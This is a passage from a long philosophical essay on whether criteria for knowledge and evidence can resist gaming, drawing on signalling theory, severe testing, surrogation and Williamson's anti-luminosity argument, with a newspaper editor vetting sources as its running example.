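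A single debate is a small sample of a person's behaviour, and the questionnaire might better predict their average over many occasions. The coded score would also be easy to game. A speaker who knew the formula could say "yes, but" more often and "obviously" less often without listening any better. Even without coaching, participants scored somewhat higher if they had just spent a few minutes writing about their most important value. Hanel and colleagues treat this as an increase in humility, and it may be one, but an employer would want to measure something more lasting.

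### Tests with right answers

Correct answers to problems are harder to fake than favorable self-ratings. The Cognitive Reflection Test uses three short problems to measure whether people check an answer that comes to mind too easily. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

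Anyone who has read the solution can repeat it without reflecting, and the problem has appeared in books, classrooms and newspapers. Haigh (2016), in *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?*, found that over half of 142 online volunteers had seen at least one of the test's problems. They averaged 2.36 out of 3, compared with 1.48 for the others, and people who had seen a particular problem nearly always solved it. *Upon Repeated Reflection* cites an analysis of six studies with about 2,500 participants, in which those who had seen the test averaged 1.65 and those who hadn't averaged 1.02. The experienced participants also did better than students at Princeton or Harvard had.

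Previous exposure to the test may explain some of this gap. In *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Stieger and Reips (2016) surveyed 2,272 people, 44% of whom had seen the test or something similar. Those people scored 0.41 standard deviations higher, but they were also younger and better educated. The test is imperfect even for people who haven't seen it before. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) used recordings of people thinking aloud as they solved verbal problems of this kind. Most of the recordings fitted the usual interpretation of the scores, but some people got the right answer without reflecting, and others reflected and still gave the tempting wrong answer.

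Researchers now try to repair the test. In a 2026 experiment on metaphors, reported in *Working memory and vocabulary knowledge sustain activation of the literal meaning*, participants answered newer trick questions mixed with straightforward ones and said which they had seen before. The researchers left the familiar questions out of the score. This is a sensible precaution with volunteers, who gain nothing by hiding what they have seen, but a job applicant would get a higher score by hiding it.

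### Quiz knowledge and credentials

Preparing for television quizzes raises the same problem, though it is harder to condemn. In *Goodhart's law*, Gasarch (2026) describes watching Ken Jennings, the *Jeopardy!* champion, name Hannibal Hamlin when asked for a nineteenth-century American vice president with the initials H.H. Gasarch also knew the answer, from reading books about presidents and vice presidents, but suspected Jennings had memorised a list for quiz shows. He felt his own knowledge was more legitimate, but found it hard to say exactly why.

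On Sosa's account, both men know that Hamlin was vice president, because each is right through a good memory, which is an intellectual virtue. A commenter on Gasarch's post mentions the scandal over the 1950s quiz show *Twenty-One*, whose producers gave contestants the answers in advance. The contestants presumably knew the answers when they gave them, but they lacked the wide knowledge that viewers took the answers to show. A right answer can therefore be good evidence that someone knows one fact but poor evidence that they know the subject.

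Gasarch suggests follow-up questions. Another commenter proposes asking about related facts, such as Hamlin's age, his wife's name and his previous occupation, to see how much else the contestant knows. If quiz shows did this regularly, contestants would study the related facts as well. But a contestant who had learned enough of them to be safe would know a good deal about Hamlin, so gaming the test would start to give him the knowledge it is meant to detect.

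Gasarch does trust Jennings's knowledge of novelty songs, because the subject comes up so rarely that Jennings is unlikely to have prepared for it. People in Chicago trusted the census for a similar reason. Gasarch would lose this trust if quiz shows started asking about novelty songs every week.

Institutions can't interview everyone at length, so they rely on credentials, which compress a lot of information into very little. In an example from The Inexact Sciences' *Surrogation*, an American grade average of 3.15 could belong to a steady B student or to a brilliant physicist who failed a compulsory literature course. Reputation works similarly, but at second hand. An editor who quotes a professor from a highly ranked law school is relying on whoever made the ranking. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) draws on a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of the *US News & World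 Report* law school rankings. These rankings give the most weight to incoming students' grades and test scores and to graduates' employment rate. None of these factors directly measures whether a given professor knows the law.

### Caring about the measure itself

The rankings also changed the people who used them. Before the rankings, according to Espeland and Sauder, law schools had different missions, such as academic research or service to a local community, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterward, a school that pursued its own mission tended to drop a few places and lose donations and applicants, so most schools gave in. Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, regards this as an ordinary case of perverse incentives, since administrators had to chase the rankings regardless of what they cared about. But many students seem to have started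 caring about the rankings themselves.

Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when people with rich, subtle or still-forming values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number. Then "the simplified version takes over" their decisions, as he puts it in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026). For example, two of his relative's friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, on a long holiday in Europe and wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps.

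Sometimes people describe their values as they always have but apply them differently. Nguyen's example of this "application capture" is an academic who would still say that she cares about truth and understanding, but who judges each of her papers by the rank of the journal that published it. The same could happen to an editor who adopts the two-source rule because it helps her print what is known. Ten years later, she still says that this is her aim, but when she asks herself whether the paper knows a story to be true, she only counts the sources, even though nobody has deceived her. According to Nguyen, she could have avoided this by regularly asking whether the rule still served her original purpose, and changing it if it didn't.

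Accounting researchers have studied a similar mistake in experiments. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) use "surrogation" to mean treating a measure as though it were the goal it stands for. In two experiments, managers did this most when their pay depended on a single measure of a goal, and less when it depended on several. A later study, *Surrogation*, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough, even without money attached, and argues that people find it mentally easier to confuse the measure with the goal than to keep them apart. Nguyen describes something similar among governments. The United Nations published its Human Development Index with a long report explaining how much the ranking oversimplified, but governments became intensely concerned with their positions even though no concrete reward depended on them.

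In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found less surrogation among managers who had helped choose the strategy that the measures represented. A newsroom might likewise do better if its reporters helped decide what counts as a well-supported story and why.

Like gamers, people whose values have been captured aim at the criterion, but they do so sincerely. A student who has come to think that learning just means getting good grades may be honest, hard-working and grateful for correction. A virtue epistemologist can say that he often succeeds through the wrong ability. But an examiner looking for signs of bad character wouldn't find any, and the student would have nothing to confess if she asked him.

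### Judging people one knows well

Perhaps it is a mistake to use a measure at all. An editor who has worked with a reporter for ten years, and has seen him drop a story he loved because one detail didn't fit, can judge that he is careful without a questionnaire. Since she applies no stated rule, a dishonest reporter has no rule to exploit, and the sceptic's argument about usable criteria doesn't obviously apply.

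Some evidence supports this. Meagher, Leman and colleagues (2015), in *Contrasting self-report and consensus ratings of intellectual humility and arrogance*, had students rate one another's humility. Strangers who had just done a set of tasks together reached no consensus about who was humble, but students who had worked together on a course for months did. In both groups, people who called themselves humble tended to overrate themselves in general, but those whom classmates called humble did not.

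But classmates can agree without being accurate, since they may only be agreeing about who is pleasant. Newswise reports that team members in the study gave better evaluations to people they saw as humble, while students who rated themselves as arrogant tended to get better grades, especially for individual work. An editor who trusted only humble people might miss some of the most knowledgeable ones.

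The acquaintances in Alfano's study had known the participants for far longer than a term, yet the two sets of ratings agreed only modestly. The acquaintances may have been the better judges, but the study can't show whether they were. The participants had also supplied the acquaintances' names, and only 107 of the 1,402 people contacted replied, so those who did were probably friends willing to do a favour.

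Alfano has raised a more general doubt about whether people have stable intellectual virtues to judge. He points to experiments in which trivial things, such as a person's mood or whether everyone else in the room agrees, have a large effect on what people believe. If most people's thinking depends so much on circumstances, a reporter who is careful in the newsroom may be careless in a war zone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies, including that people's surroundings can support good thinking, so that a careful newsroom makes up for its reporters' defects. Turri replies that knowledge doesn't require reliability. In his experiments on seeing and remembering, about 80% of people said that a character knew something, whether that character was usually right or usually wrong. This may rescue the theory of knowledge, but an editor still wants sources who are usually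 right.

Acquaintance also doesn't work on a large scale. The editor can know perhaps a few dozen people this well, and she can't fully convey her judgement to anyone else. If another newspaper asks about her reporter, she can write a letter calling him careful. To the editor who receives it, the letter is only a credential, and a careless reporter could get a similar one from a friend.

A person can work out what a particular editor admires and supply it, even when she deals with him closely. After forty true stories, she would have said that she knew her source well, but he had to bring her those stories first.

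## The proposal to make gaming cost more than it gains

The source who planted one lie had to find forty true stories first, which someone with less to gain wouldn't have bothered to do. So perhaps a criterion doesn't have to be impossible to game, as long as gaming it takes more effort than it is worth. An editor who takes this view can agree with the sceptic that people can game every usable criterion.

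### When faking pays

The idea comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from spending his time and money in other ways. By the same reasoning, a false claimant will refrain from faking when

cost of faking + (chance of detection × penalty) > benefit of passing.

Suppose a man gains 100 by arranging a false story, loses 10 recruiting two plausible people to tell it, and would lose another 300 if exposed. He breaks even when the chance of exposure is 30%. At 20%, his expected loss is 10 + 0.2 × 300 = 70, so the lie is worth telling, but at 35% it is 115, which is more than he gains.

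This assumes that he keeps the benefit even if someone exposes him, as when the truth comes out after the story has swung an election. If the editor catches him before she prints the story, he loses the benefit too, and the break-even point falls to 22.5%. A check before publication therefore deters more than an equally good check afterwards.

In the formula, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection. But an editor can impose few penalties. She can refuse to deal with the man again or name him in print, and neither will bother someone who is about to leave the country. Becker also mentions that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than the severity of the punishment does.

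The benefit of gaming a rule varies from person to person. A rule that stops a man with a grudge may not stop an investor who will make a fortune if a company's shares fall, so an editor has reason to demand more evidence for stories that someone could profit from inventing. Deterring only some of the forgers also helps her. When somebody arranged confirmation for one false claim in ten, the likelihood ratio of the two-source rule fell from 64 to a little under 6. If nine in ten of those forgers give up, the ratio recovers to about 32.

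### Why passing must be cheaper for the honest

The editor could deter the arranger by charging 101 to submit a story, but the fee would also deter most honest sources. A cost can separate true claims from false ones only if it is higher for the false ones.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked this out for employers, who can't observe how productive applicants are before hiring them. In his example, some people produce 1 and others produce 2. An amount y of education costs the first group y but the second only y/2, and it makes nobody more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a level y\* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive people will do without education if

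1 > 2 − y\*,

and the more productive will get it if

2 − y\*/2 > 1.

Both conditions hold when y\* is between 1 and 2. At 1.5, a less productive person would have only 0.5 left after paying for an education, so he takes 1 without it, while a more productive person keeps 1.25 after paying. The employer can then tell the groups apart perfectly, although education has taught nobody anything useful. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer could not tell them apart.

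The two-source rule often makes a false story harder to support than a true one. A man who really saw the minister enter a clinic can probably name someone else who was there, whereas a man who made it up has to recruit a liar. But the rule can favour liars when a true story has only one witness. A clerk who alone has seen a fraudulent ledger may be unable to find a second source, while a public relations firm can supply two for a false story within hours.

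Spence also shows that raising the required level doesn't always help. Any level between 1 and 2 sorts people perfectly, so raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 only makes the more productive people spend more. Signalling can also leave everybody worse off. If the two groups are equally large and nobody can signal, the employer will pay everyone the average of 1.5, which is more than either group keeps in the example.

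### Would a false claim have failed?

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025) sets two requirements for data from a test to support a claim. The claim must agree with the data, and it must be highly probable that the claim would not have passed the test so well if it were false. She calls this severity. Sincerely trying to find flaws is not enough to achieve it, because the method must also be good at finding them.

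Committing to an analysis beforehand helps because it keeps the test severe. Suppose a researcher tests twenty unrelated hypotheses, all false, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If he publishes only that one, readers will think luck had only a 5% chance of producing the result. The search takes an afternoon, and nobody can detect it from the published paper. If he has to register a single hypothesis and a method of analysis before he sees the data, the chance of a false success is 5%. He can still cheat, but readers can compare the paper with the registered plan.

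Not every statistician agrees that the search affects the evidence. Some prefer Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the data under one hypothesis by their probability under another. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers accept that a Bayes factor is the same whether or not the test was severe. Mayo objects that a researcher can then obtain strong evidence by making up a hypothesis to fit the data. She also objects that a Bayes factor compares a hypothesis only with a chosen rival. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favours "90% of swans are white" infinitely over that rival, but the same swan does almost nothing to rule out a figure of 30% or 60%.

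A Bayesian can reply that a hypothesis tailored to the data was improbable to begin with, and Mayo acknowledges that her second complaint is about Bayes factor tests, not Bayesian inference in general. The likelihood ratio of a pass avoids the first problem if it is calculated from how often false claims pass the whole procedure, including any search before the test.

Severity is close to Nozick's sensitivity, applied to a test instead of a belief. It also depends on who is trying to pass the test. With the earlier figures, false stories from ordinary sources fail the two-source rule 99% of the time, but an arranger's false stories never fail. To know how severe her rule is, an editor therefore has to ask how often false stories would fail it if somebody badly wanted them to pass.

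### Surprise, repetition and variety

Suppose a story contains twenty details that the editor could check, and she has time for three. If everyone knows which three, a forger can prepare those and pass. If she picks them at random, a forger who has prepared ten of the twenty has only about a 10.5% chance of having prepared all three, so her chance of catching him is nearly 90%, far above the break-even point. But random checks would never catch a forger who had prepared all twenty. They can only force him to prepare every detail, which deters him if that takes too much work.

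Secrecy about how a supervisor will weigh different results works in a similar way. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study an employee with two tasks who knows which is easier, though his employer doesn't. If he also knows how the employer will reward each task, he concentrates on the easy one. If he dislikes risk and can't tell which task will count for more, he has a reason to work at both. The paper identifies conditions under which vague schemes beat transparent ones. But *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) finds that randomization has no value in its model of applicants who can alter their attributes at a cost.

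Repeating an investigation raises the chance of detection, provided the second investigator does more than call the first one's sources. If one newspaper has a 20% chance of exposing the arranger, faking is worth the risk. If a second newspaper investigates independently with the same chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8² = 36%, and faking is no longer worth the risk. In science, a second laboratory can expose lucky results in the same way. Mayo notes that effects found by searching through data often disappear when others repeat the study under stricter rules.

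Using criteria that take different skills to fake also helps. A man who can recruit two talkers can probably recruit a third, so a three-source rule adds little to his work. If the editor also wants a bank record and a photograph, he needs a forger and an image editor too, and the three fakes have to agree with one another. It is less clear whether she should apply such criteria together or one after another. In *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, the answer depends on whether applicants respond by faking the qualities under test or by acquiring them.

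An institution can also reduce the benefit of passing. The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* recommends that managers use several overlapping measures, replace them regularly, and use them to decide where to investigate further instead of attaching high stakes to them. A forger gains much less from two fake sources if they only lead a reporter to visit him. The post adds that the underlying problem for managers who worry about gaming is that they don't trust the people they manage.

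### Evidence that depends on what a person did

Courts also have to think about incentives, which may explain a puzzle in the law of evidence. Suppose a bus has caused an accident. In one version, a witness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In another, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. The probability that the bus was the company's is the same in both, yet courts will usually accept the witness's testimony and refuse to hold the company liable on its share of the buses alone.

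Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, first offer an explanation from epistemology. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably have said so, but the market shares would have been the same. This makes a belief based on the witness sensitive, unlike one based on market shares. They then deny that this difference should matter to a court. They ask readers to choose a legal system for their own children. One has better epistemic credentials, for instance because it convicts only when the court knows the accused is guilty. The other convicts fewer innocent people. They think anyone who chose the first would be making a fetish of knowledge.

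Their own reason for distrusting statistical evidence develops an argument by the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico. Suppose John is outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket or sneak in. If courts convict on statistics, he will be convicted whether or not he pays when 98% of the crowd have sneaked in, and acquitted whether or not he pays when nearly everyone has bought a ticket. Either way, paying doesn't change his risk of conviction, so the law gives him no incentive to pay. Suppose instead that courts rely on a guard who is right 70% of the time about who paid. John's chance of conviction is then 70% if he sneaks in and 30% if he buys a ticket, so buying a ticket reduces his risk by 40 percentage points.

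The "chance of detection" in the condition for faking must therefore mean the extra chance of punishment that faking brings. The 35% chance that kept the arranger at home would not deter someone who faced the same 35% chance of punishment for doing nothing. If an editor bans every source from a disreputable ministry, regardless of what they have told her, sources who expect the ban have no reason to be truthful.

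This also counts against trying to prevent gaming by relying only on facts that people can't change. Spence calls such facts "indices" and calls things that people can alter "signals." John can't fake the crowd's statistics, but because he can't change them, a rule that relies only on them can't reward him for buying a ticket.

Enoch and colleagues accept that incentives are often more complicated than in John's case. Using a person's past offences against him weakens his reason to behave once he has a bad record, but strengthens his reason not to acquire one. DNA evidence is statistical in a sense, yet it depends on what the accused did, and offenders can rarely predict whether investigators will find a match. Where statistical evidence does not harm incentives, they see no practical reason to reject it. Michael Pardo has objected that courts should care about safety instead of sensitivity.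 In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account and question the value of safety in this setting.

### Arms races

A better test makes a pass more valuable, which gives people more reason to fake one. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer with a new worker on probation. A good worker always works hard, while a bad one can either shirk or make the effort to imitate a good one. The employer can look for proof of hard work, and hire him permanently if she finds it, or for proof of shirking, and fire him. The harder she looks for either, the more reason a bad worker has to imitate, because imitation is more likely to get him hired or shirking is more likely to get him fired. Beyond some point he starts to imitate, and she learns nothing from the test. She therefore has to test gently enough that he doesn't bother, which takes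 time. If imitation takes little effort and probation is expensive, testing isn't worthwhile, and she hires or fires at once based on what she already believes.

The editor's trust in a source with forty true stories makes imitating such a source worthwhile. But in the model, whenever probation takes place, the employer ends up hiring only good workers and firing only bad ones, so the threat of imitation takes up her time without making her decisions less accurate. Becker offers another reply. He asked how many offences society should permit, since catching every offender would cost more than the offences do. Similarly, an editor who checked every story until no forgery could survive would never publish a newspaper.

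### Honest people who fail

Harder tests can also shut out people with true claims, like the clerk with the ledger. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study the best test to set when people can fake what goes into it, as car manufacturers did with software that reduced emissions only during official testing. They find that the designer should set the pass mark above the standard she cares about, and let people who meet that standard cheat to reach the pass mark.

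Suppose that everyone who deserves at least 50 marks out of 100 ought to pass an exam, a pass is worth 100 units to a candidate, and each faked mark costs him 5. The examiner sets the pass mark at 70. A candidate who deserves 49 would have to spend 105 to reach it, so he gives up. One who deserves 60 spends 50 and passes. Everyone who ought to pass does, but those who deserve less than 70 have to fake the marks they lack.

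If a pass is worth 100 and faking costs only 1 per mark, even a pass mark of 100 won't deter a candidate who deserves 40, because he gains 40 by faking the other 60 marks. To keep him honest, the examiner has to give him a 40% chance of passing on his real mark. If faking costs even less, the best available test sometimes fails people who deserve to pass.

Better detection can help without a higher pass mark. A designer who can see how much someone has faked can discount his result, and Perez-Richet and Skreta find that this helps most when faking takes little effort or money. If it takes none, she can learn nothing from the test unless she can see the faking. An editor who spends her money on tracing links between sources, instead of demanding a third source, also puts more of the burden on liars. She may still punish an honest source by mistake, so he needs a way to appeal.

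### Secret rules

It seems unfair to judge people by rules they can't see. A source who doesn't know what evidence the editor wants can't collect it, even if his story is true. Ederer and his co-authors count the extra risk to the person judged as the main drawback of opacity. The unfairness is worse when more is at stake. COMPAS is an algorithm that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, and courts can use its predictions in sentencing. Its designers had to decide whether to include data on social and economic status, which improves the predictions but tends to mean longer sentences for poorer people. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argues that the public has a strong claim to know how such a system works, because mistakes do so much harm and experts in machine learning aren't experts in fairness.

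Much of this objection is answered if the institution publishes the rule and keeps secret only which items are drawn for checking. Students accept exams in which they know the syllabus but not the questions. The editor can likewise tell each source that she will check three details of his story, without saying which.

### What transparency does to experts

Publishing the rules creates a different problem, the main subject of Nguyen's paper. The public wants experts to justify what they do, but many of the experts' reasons make sense only to other experts. A skilled paediatrician can often tell at a glance that a baby is ill without being able to explain how. If she has to answer to people who lack her training, she may give them an invented reason, which Nguyen calls deception. She may do only what she can justify to them, which he calls limitation. Or she may start to make her decisions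 for the reasons they understand, which he calls guidance.

His examples suggest that the damage can be serious. For years, Charity Navigator rated charities for donors mainly by how little they spent on running costs. Charities competed for better ratings by employing too few people to do their work well. The US State Department judged other countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by counting convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, and so would appear to be failing.

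The same objection applies to the safeguards against gaming. An editor who commits in advance to a fixed set of checks can't act on her sense that a witness is holding something back. Other experts could do the checking, since an experienced editor at another paper would understand her hunch. Nguyen points out that the public must then decide whether to trust the second editor. He doesn't think any solution is painless, and recommends close monitoring where corruption is likely and the monitors are careful and well-intentioned. An editor could follow this advice by using her hunches to decide which stories to investigate and fixed checks to decide which to print. She would then be unable to print some true stories that only an expert could recognise as true.

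Nguyen finds some hope in a suggestion by the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Anyone can see that bridges stay up, which is a reason to trust engineers. The engineers trust certain materials scientists, who trust certain physicists, so an outsider can trust the physicists without understanding their work. An editor could start from sources whose predictions she has seen come true, and ask them whom they trust about matters that nobody will settle in public. But she would be relying on judgements she can't check, and a forger would have to deceive only one person in the chain.

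## Whether we can tell that a definition is met

The main complaint against accepting only evidence that guarantees truth was that an editor can't always tell when she has it. How serious this is depends on whether any standard does better. It seems fair to want one that does, since a reporter would have reason to complain if his newspaper fired him for breaking a rule he had no way of knowing he was breaking. 3:16 AM's *Why Williamson’s Account of Anti-Luminosity Has Important Implications For Educational Assessment* describes a similar thought about rationality, that a standard for people with limited information shouldn't make hidden demands on them.

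Williamson (2008), in *Why epistemology cannot be operationalized*, uses "operational epistemology" for the attempt to find rules for thinking with which a person is, in principle, always in a position to know whether they are complying. He argues that only trivial rules qualify. A criterion can be operational without meeting such a strict requirement. The two-source rule, for example, can be operational even if the editor is occasionally unsure whether a source has confirmed a story.

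### The cold morning

Williamson's best-known argument is in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). He calls a condition luminous if, whenever it holds, one is in a position to know that it holds. Someone is in a position to know something if nothing prevents them from knowing it, so that they will know it if they do what they can to settle the question. Feelings seem the most likely conditions to be luminous, so he chose feeling cold as his example.

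A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she pays close attention to whether she feels cold. If dawn is at six o'clock, the morning contains 21.6 million milliseconds, and she can't notice any change in her feelings from one to the next. Suppose that feeling cold is luminous. Then four claims seem to be true:

1. At dawn she feels cold.
2. Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does.
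3. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
4. At noon she doesn't feel cold.

The first two claims imply that she knows at dawn that she feels cold. The third then implies that she still feels cold a millisecond later, and the second implies that she knows that too. If we repeat these two steps all morning, we conclude that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts the fourth claim. The first and fourth claims only describe the morning, so one of the other two must be false. Williamson rejects the second, which says that feeling cold is luminous.

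The argument then depends on the third claim, the margin-for-error premise. Suppose she stopped feeling cold a millisecond from now. She would be almost as confident then as she is now, and she would be wrong. Williamson thinks a belief so close to error isn't reliable enough to be knowledge.

The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but its margin-for-error premise is weaker. The heap-style premise would be "if she feels cold at one moment, she feels cold at the next", which must be false at some point in the morning. The margin-for-error premise allows for a last moment at which she feels cold, and implies only that she doesn't then know that she does.

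The same reasoning applies wherever a condition can fade in stages too small to notice. Berker's *Luminosity Regained* suggests a pain that slowly subsides, or a computer seen through eyes that gradually blur. An editor could arrange many possible answers from sources in a series that runs from "Yes, that's true" through "I wouldn't steer you away from it" to "I can't help you", with each answer barely weaker as confirmation than the one before. Some of the answers will count as confirmations even though she isn't in a position to know that they do.

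### Probability instead of knowledge

Williamson's 2008 paper extends the argument to probabilities, to answer the possible suggestion that the argument reveals an oddity in the everyday concept of knowledge and that a more scientific epistemology should use probabilities. 3:16 AM reconstructs several of the probabilistic versions from a lecture Williamson gave in 2012.

The simplest proposal, that a condition has probability one on a person's evidence whenever it holds, can fail when the evidence is imprecise. Suppose the woman stops feeling cold at 10:00, and her evidence tells her how far the warming has gone only to within ten minutes either way. At 9:55 she can't exclude any point between 9:45 and 10:05. If all of these are equally likely, the probability that she feels cold is only 75%, although she does. If she were better at noticing changes, the problem would be smaller but would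 remain, because the probability is below one as long as she can't exclude some stretch of time after the feeling stops.

A lower threshold fails too. In the same example, the probability falls to 90% at 9:52 and 55% at 9:59. It approaches 50% as the change gets closer, because her evidence then favours neither side. So for any threshold above 50%, she will sometimes feel cold when the probability is below it. Using a threshold also gives up much of luminosity's appeal, because people who think that we can always tell when we are in pain don't mean that our evidence makes it 90% likely.

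An editor might reply that she doesn't need every true story to be probable, since her rule is to print a story only if it is at least 95% likely on her evidence. But then she has to tell whether a story is 95% likely or only 94%. If her evidence can weaken in stages too small to notice, she won't always be able to tell whether she is following her rule.

The subtlest proposal uses expected values, which are averages weighted by probability. Suppose a clock can show the times 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and it looks blurred. When the time is 4, a person's evidence gives a probability of one third each to 3, 4 and 5. They don't know what time it is, but the time they should expect is

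(3 + 4 + 5) ÷ 3 = 4,

which is correct. If this always happened, a person could put the expected value into their calculations and get the right answer without knowing the actual one.

The expected time doesn't always match the actual time, even on this clock. When the time is 5, there is no later time to balance the earlier one, so if the person gives 4 and 5 a probability of one half each, the expected time is 4.5. Similarly, wherever a quantity reaches its maximum, any chance of a lower value puts the average below that maximum. The two can be equal only if the quantity also has its maximum value in every situation the person can't exclude. The same must then be true of the situations they couldn't exclude from there, and so on until the quantity has the same value everywhere. Such a quantity always matches its expected value, but it is useless as evidence because learning it never helps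 anyone find out which situation they are in.

Taking expectations of expectations makes things worse. On the five-step clock, the expected times are 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5. Averaging those the same way gives roughly 1.75, 2.17, 3, 3.83 and 4.25. Each repetition brings the numbers closer to 3, until the result is the same whatever the time.

### Knowing without being able to tell

These results would matter less if people could tell when they know something. In *Very Improbable Knowing*, Williamson (2013) argues that people can know something even when their evidence makes it very unlikely that they know it. He imagines a clock with one hand and an unmarked face. Suppose the hand can point to any minute, and someone looking from across the room can judge its position to within five minutes. At exactly 4:00, the most they can know is that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05.

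They know that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05 only if it is exactly 4:00. At 4:01 they couldn't rule out 4:06, so they wouldn't know that the time was no later than 4:05. But as far as they can tell, the hand could be at any of eleven positions. If these are equally likely, the probability that they know the time is in that range is 1 in 11, even though they do know it. If the hand can point to any second, the probability falls to 1 in 601. Requiring a wider margin for knowledge doesn't help, because it increases the number of positions they can't rule out. Williamson extends the result to rational belief, which, unlike knowledge, doesn't have to be true.

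The example also suggests that we can deal with the problem by making less precise claims. At 4:00, the same person knows that the time is between 3:50 and 4:10, and would know this at any time from 3:55 to 4:05, so they know that they know it. Each further level of knowing that they know requires widening the range by another five minutes on either side. A reporter who estimates the size of a crowd can do much the same by printing a wider range than she thinks she needs.

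### Objections to the margin for error

Most critics of the argument reject the margin-for-error premise. Berker accepts, for the sake of argument, that knowledge requires safety. But safety rules out only false beliefs in similar situations, so it allows similar situations in which the claim is false, as long as the person doesn't believe it. If the woman stopped believing that she was cold at exactly the moment she stopped feeling cold, her beliefs could be safe right up to that moment. Williamson has to assume that beliefs about feelings can fail to match the feelings even after ideal reflection, and Berker objects that defenders of luminosity deny this.

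In *Luminous Margins*, Weatherson (2004) uses a lucky guess to argue that safety is a property of beliefs, not just of their contents. Suppose a man correctly guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438. Since arithmetic doesn't vary, what he believes is true in every similar situation, but he still doesn't know it, because he could easily have guessed 338. Weatherson then imagines a man whose feeling of cold is itself a belief that he feels cold. The belief stops when the feeling does, so it is never false. Weatherson leaves open whether people are like this, so he accepts that we may have no luminous states.

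Srinivasan's reply depends on what human beings are like. *Are We Luminous?* (Srinivasan, 2013) concedes that the woman's belief might stop at exactly the right moment on the morning in question. But the belief could easily have lasted slightly longer, even if her feelings had been the same. It would then have been false, which is enough to make her actual belief unsafe. For readers who think that careful attention makes such a lag impossible, Srinivasan has a second argument, about how confident the woman is. Even if outright belief ends abruptly, a person with limited powers of discrimination won't go from very confident to very doubtful in a millisecond, so she will be confident of a falsehood just after the feeling ends.

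*Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* (De Rizzo, 2025) examines whether belief itself escapes the argument. It begins with another of Williamson's arguments, in which Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree. The tree is 666 inches tall, but Magoo can't judge its height to the nearest inch. He knows that if it were 2 inches tall, he wouldn't know that it wasn't 1 inch tall. He also knows that it isn't 1 inch tall. If he always knew when he knew something, he could combine these facts and conclude that the tree isn't 2 inches tall. Repeating this reasoning would lead him to know that it isn't 666 inches tall, which is impossible because it is. So either he doesn't always know when he knows something, or he can't always extend his knowledge by logic.

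If we replace knowledge with belief throughout, the argument ends with Magoo believing something false about the tree, which is possible. De Rizzo also thinks people can resist the cold-morning argument when it is applied to belief. Srinivasan's second argument relies on degrees of confidence, but if believing consists in having enough confidence, confidence and belief may be too closely connected to differ in the way the argument requires.

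This matters for the proposal to reward honest forecasts, because a source can report the probability he believes only if he can tell what it is. Even if Williamson is right about belief, the problem is small in practice, because the Brier score hardly penalises small misreports.

Berker also suggests that defenders of luminosity could fall back on the claim that people may always be in a position to believe with justification that a condition holds, even if they can't always know it. In *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency*, Smithies argues that a version of Williamson's argument threatens this claim too. Someone looking at a hen with three speckles can justifiably believe that they are seeing three, but they can't do the same with 48. Smithies still defends a kind of transparency, by separating what a person's evidence supports from what they are able to believe reliably. That distinction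 may help a theory of evidence, but an examiner or an editor has to work with what she can tell.

The critics' strongest point is about feelings, and it doesn't extend to most of the evidence that institutions use. Perhaps a person can't feel cold without believing it, but an editor's two sources can have the same informant without the editor believing that they do. So people can't always tell whether their evidence about the world outside the mind meets a definition, even if Berker and Weatherson are right about the mind.

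### What a strict definition can and can't borrow

Defenders of truth-guaranteeing evidence can use this result. If people can't always recognise their own feelings of cold, then a definition of sufficient evidence isn't especially flawed because they can't always recognise when they meet it. We keep using the word "cold" even though there are a few moments in the middle of a morning when we can't tell whether it applies.

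But this defence is weaker than it looks, because it concerns a different kind of failure. As Weatherson points out, the counterexamples that Williamson's argument produces are always borderline cases. The woman knew perfectly well that she felt cold at dawn. A good forgery, by contrast, can deceive an editor in a case that isn't borderline, since the minister's letter is either genuine or forged. The editor misses the difference because the forger has made two very different situations look alike, so her failures needn't be rare or confined to a narrow range.

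A definition is clearly useful if its users misjudge whether it is met only in cases near the boundary. If anyone who takes enough trouble can deceive them, the definition may still be correct, but they need another way to find out when it is met. The argument against luminosity gives the editor no reason to prefer one definition to another. To choose, she needs to know how often each would mislead her.

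### The problem of the criterion

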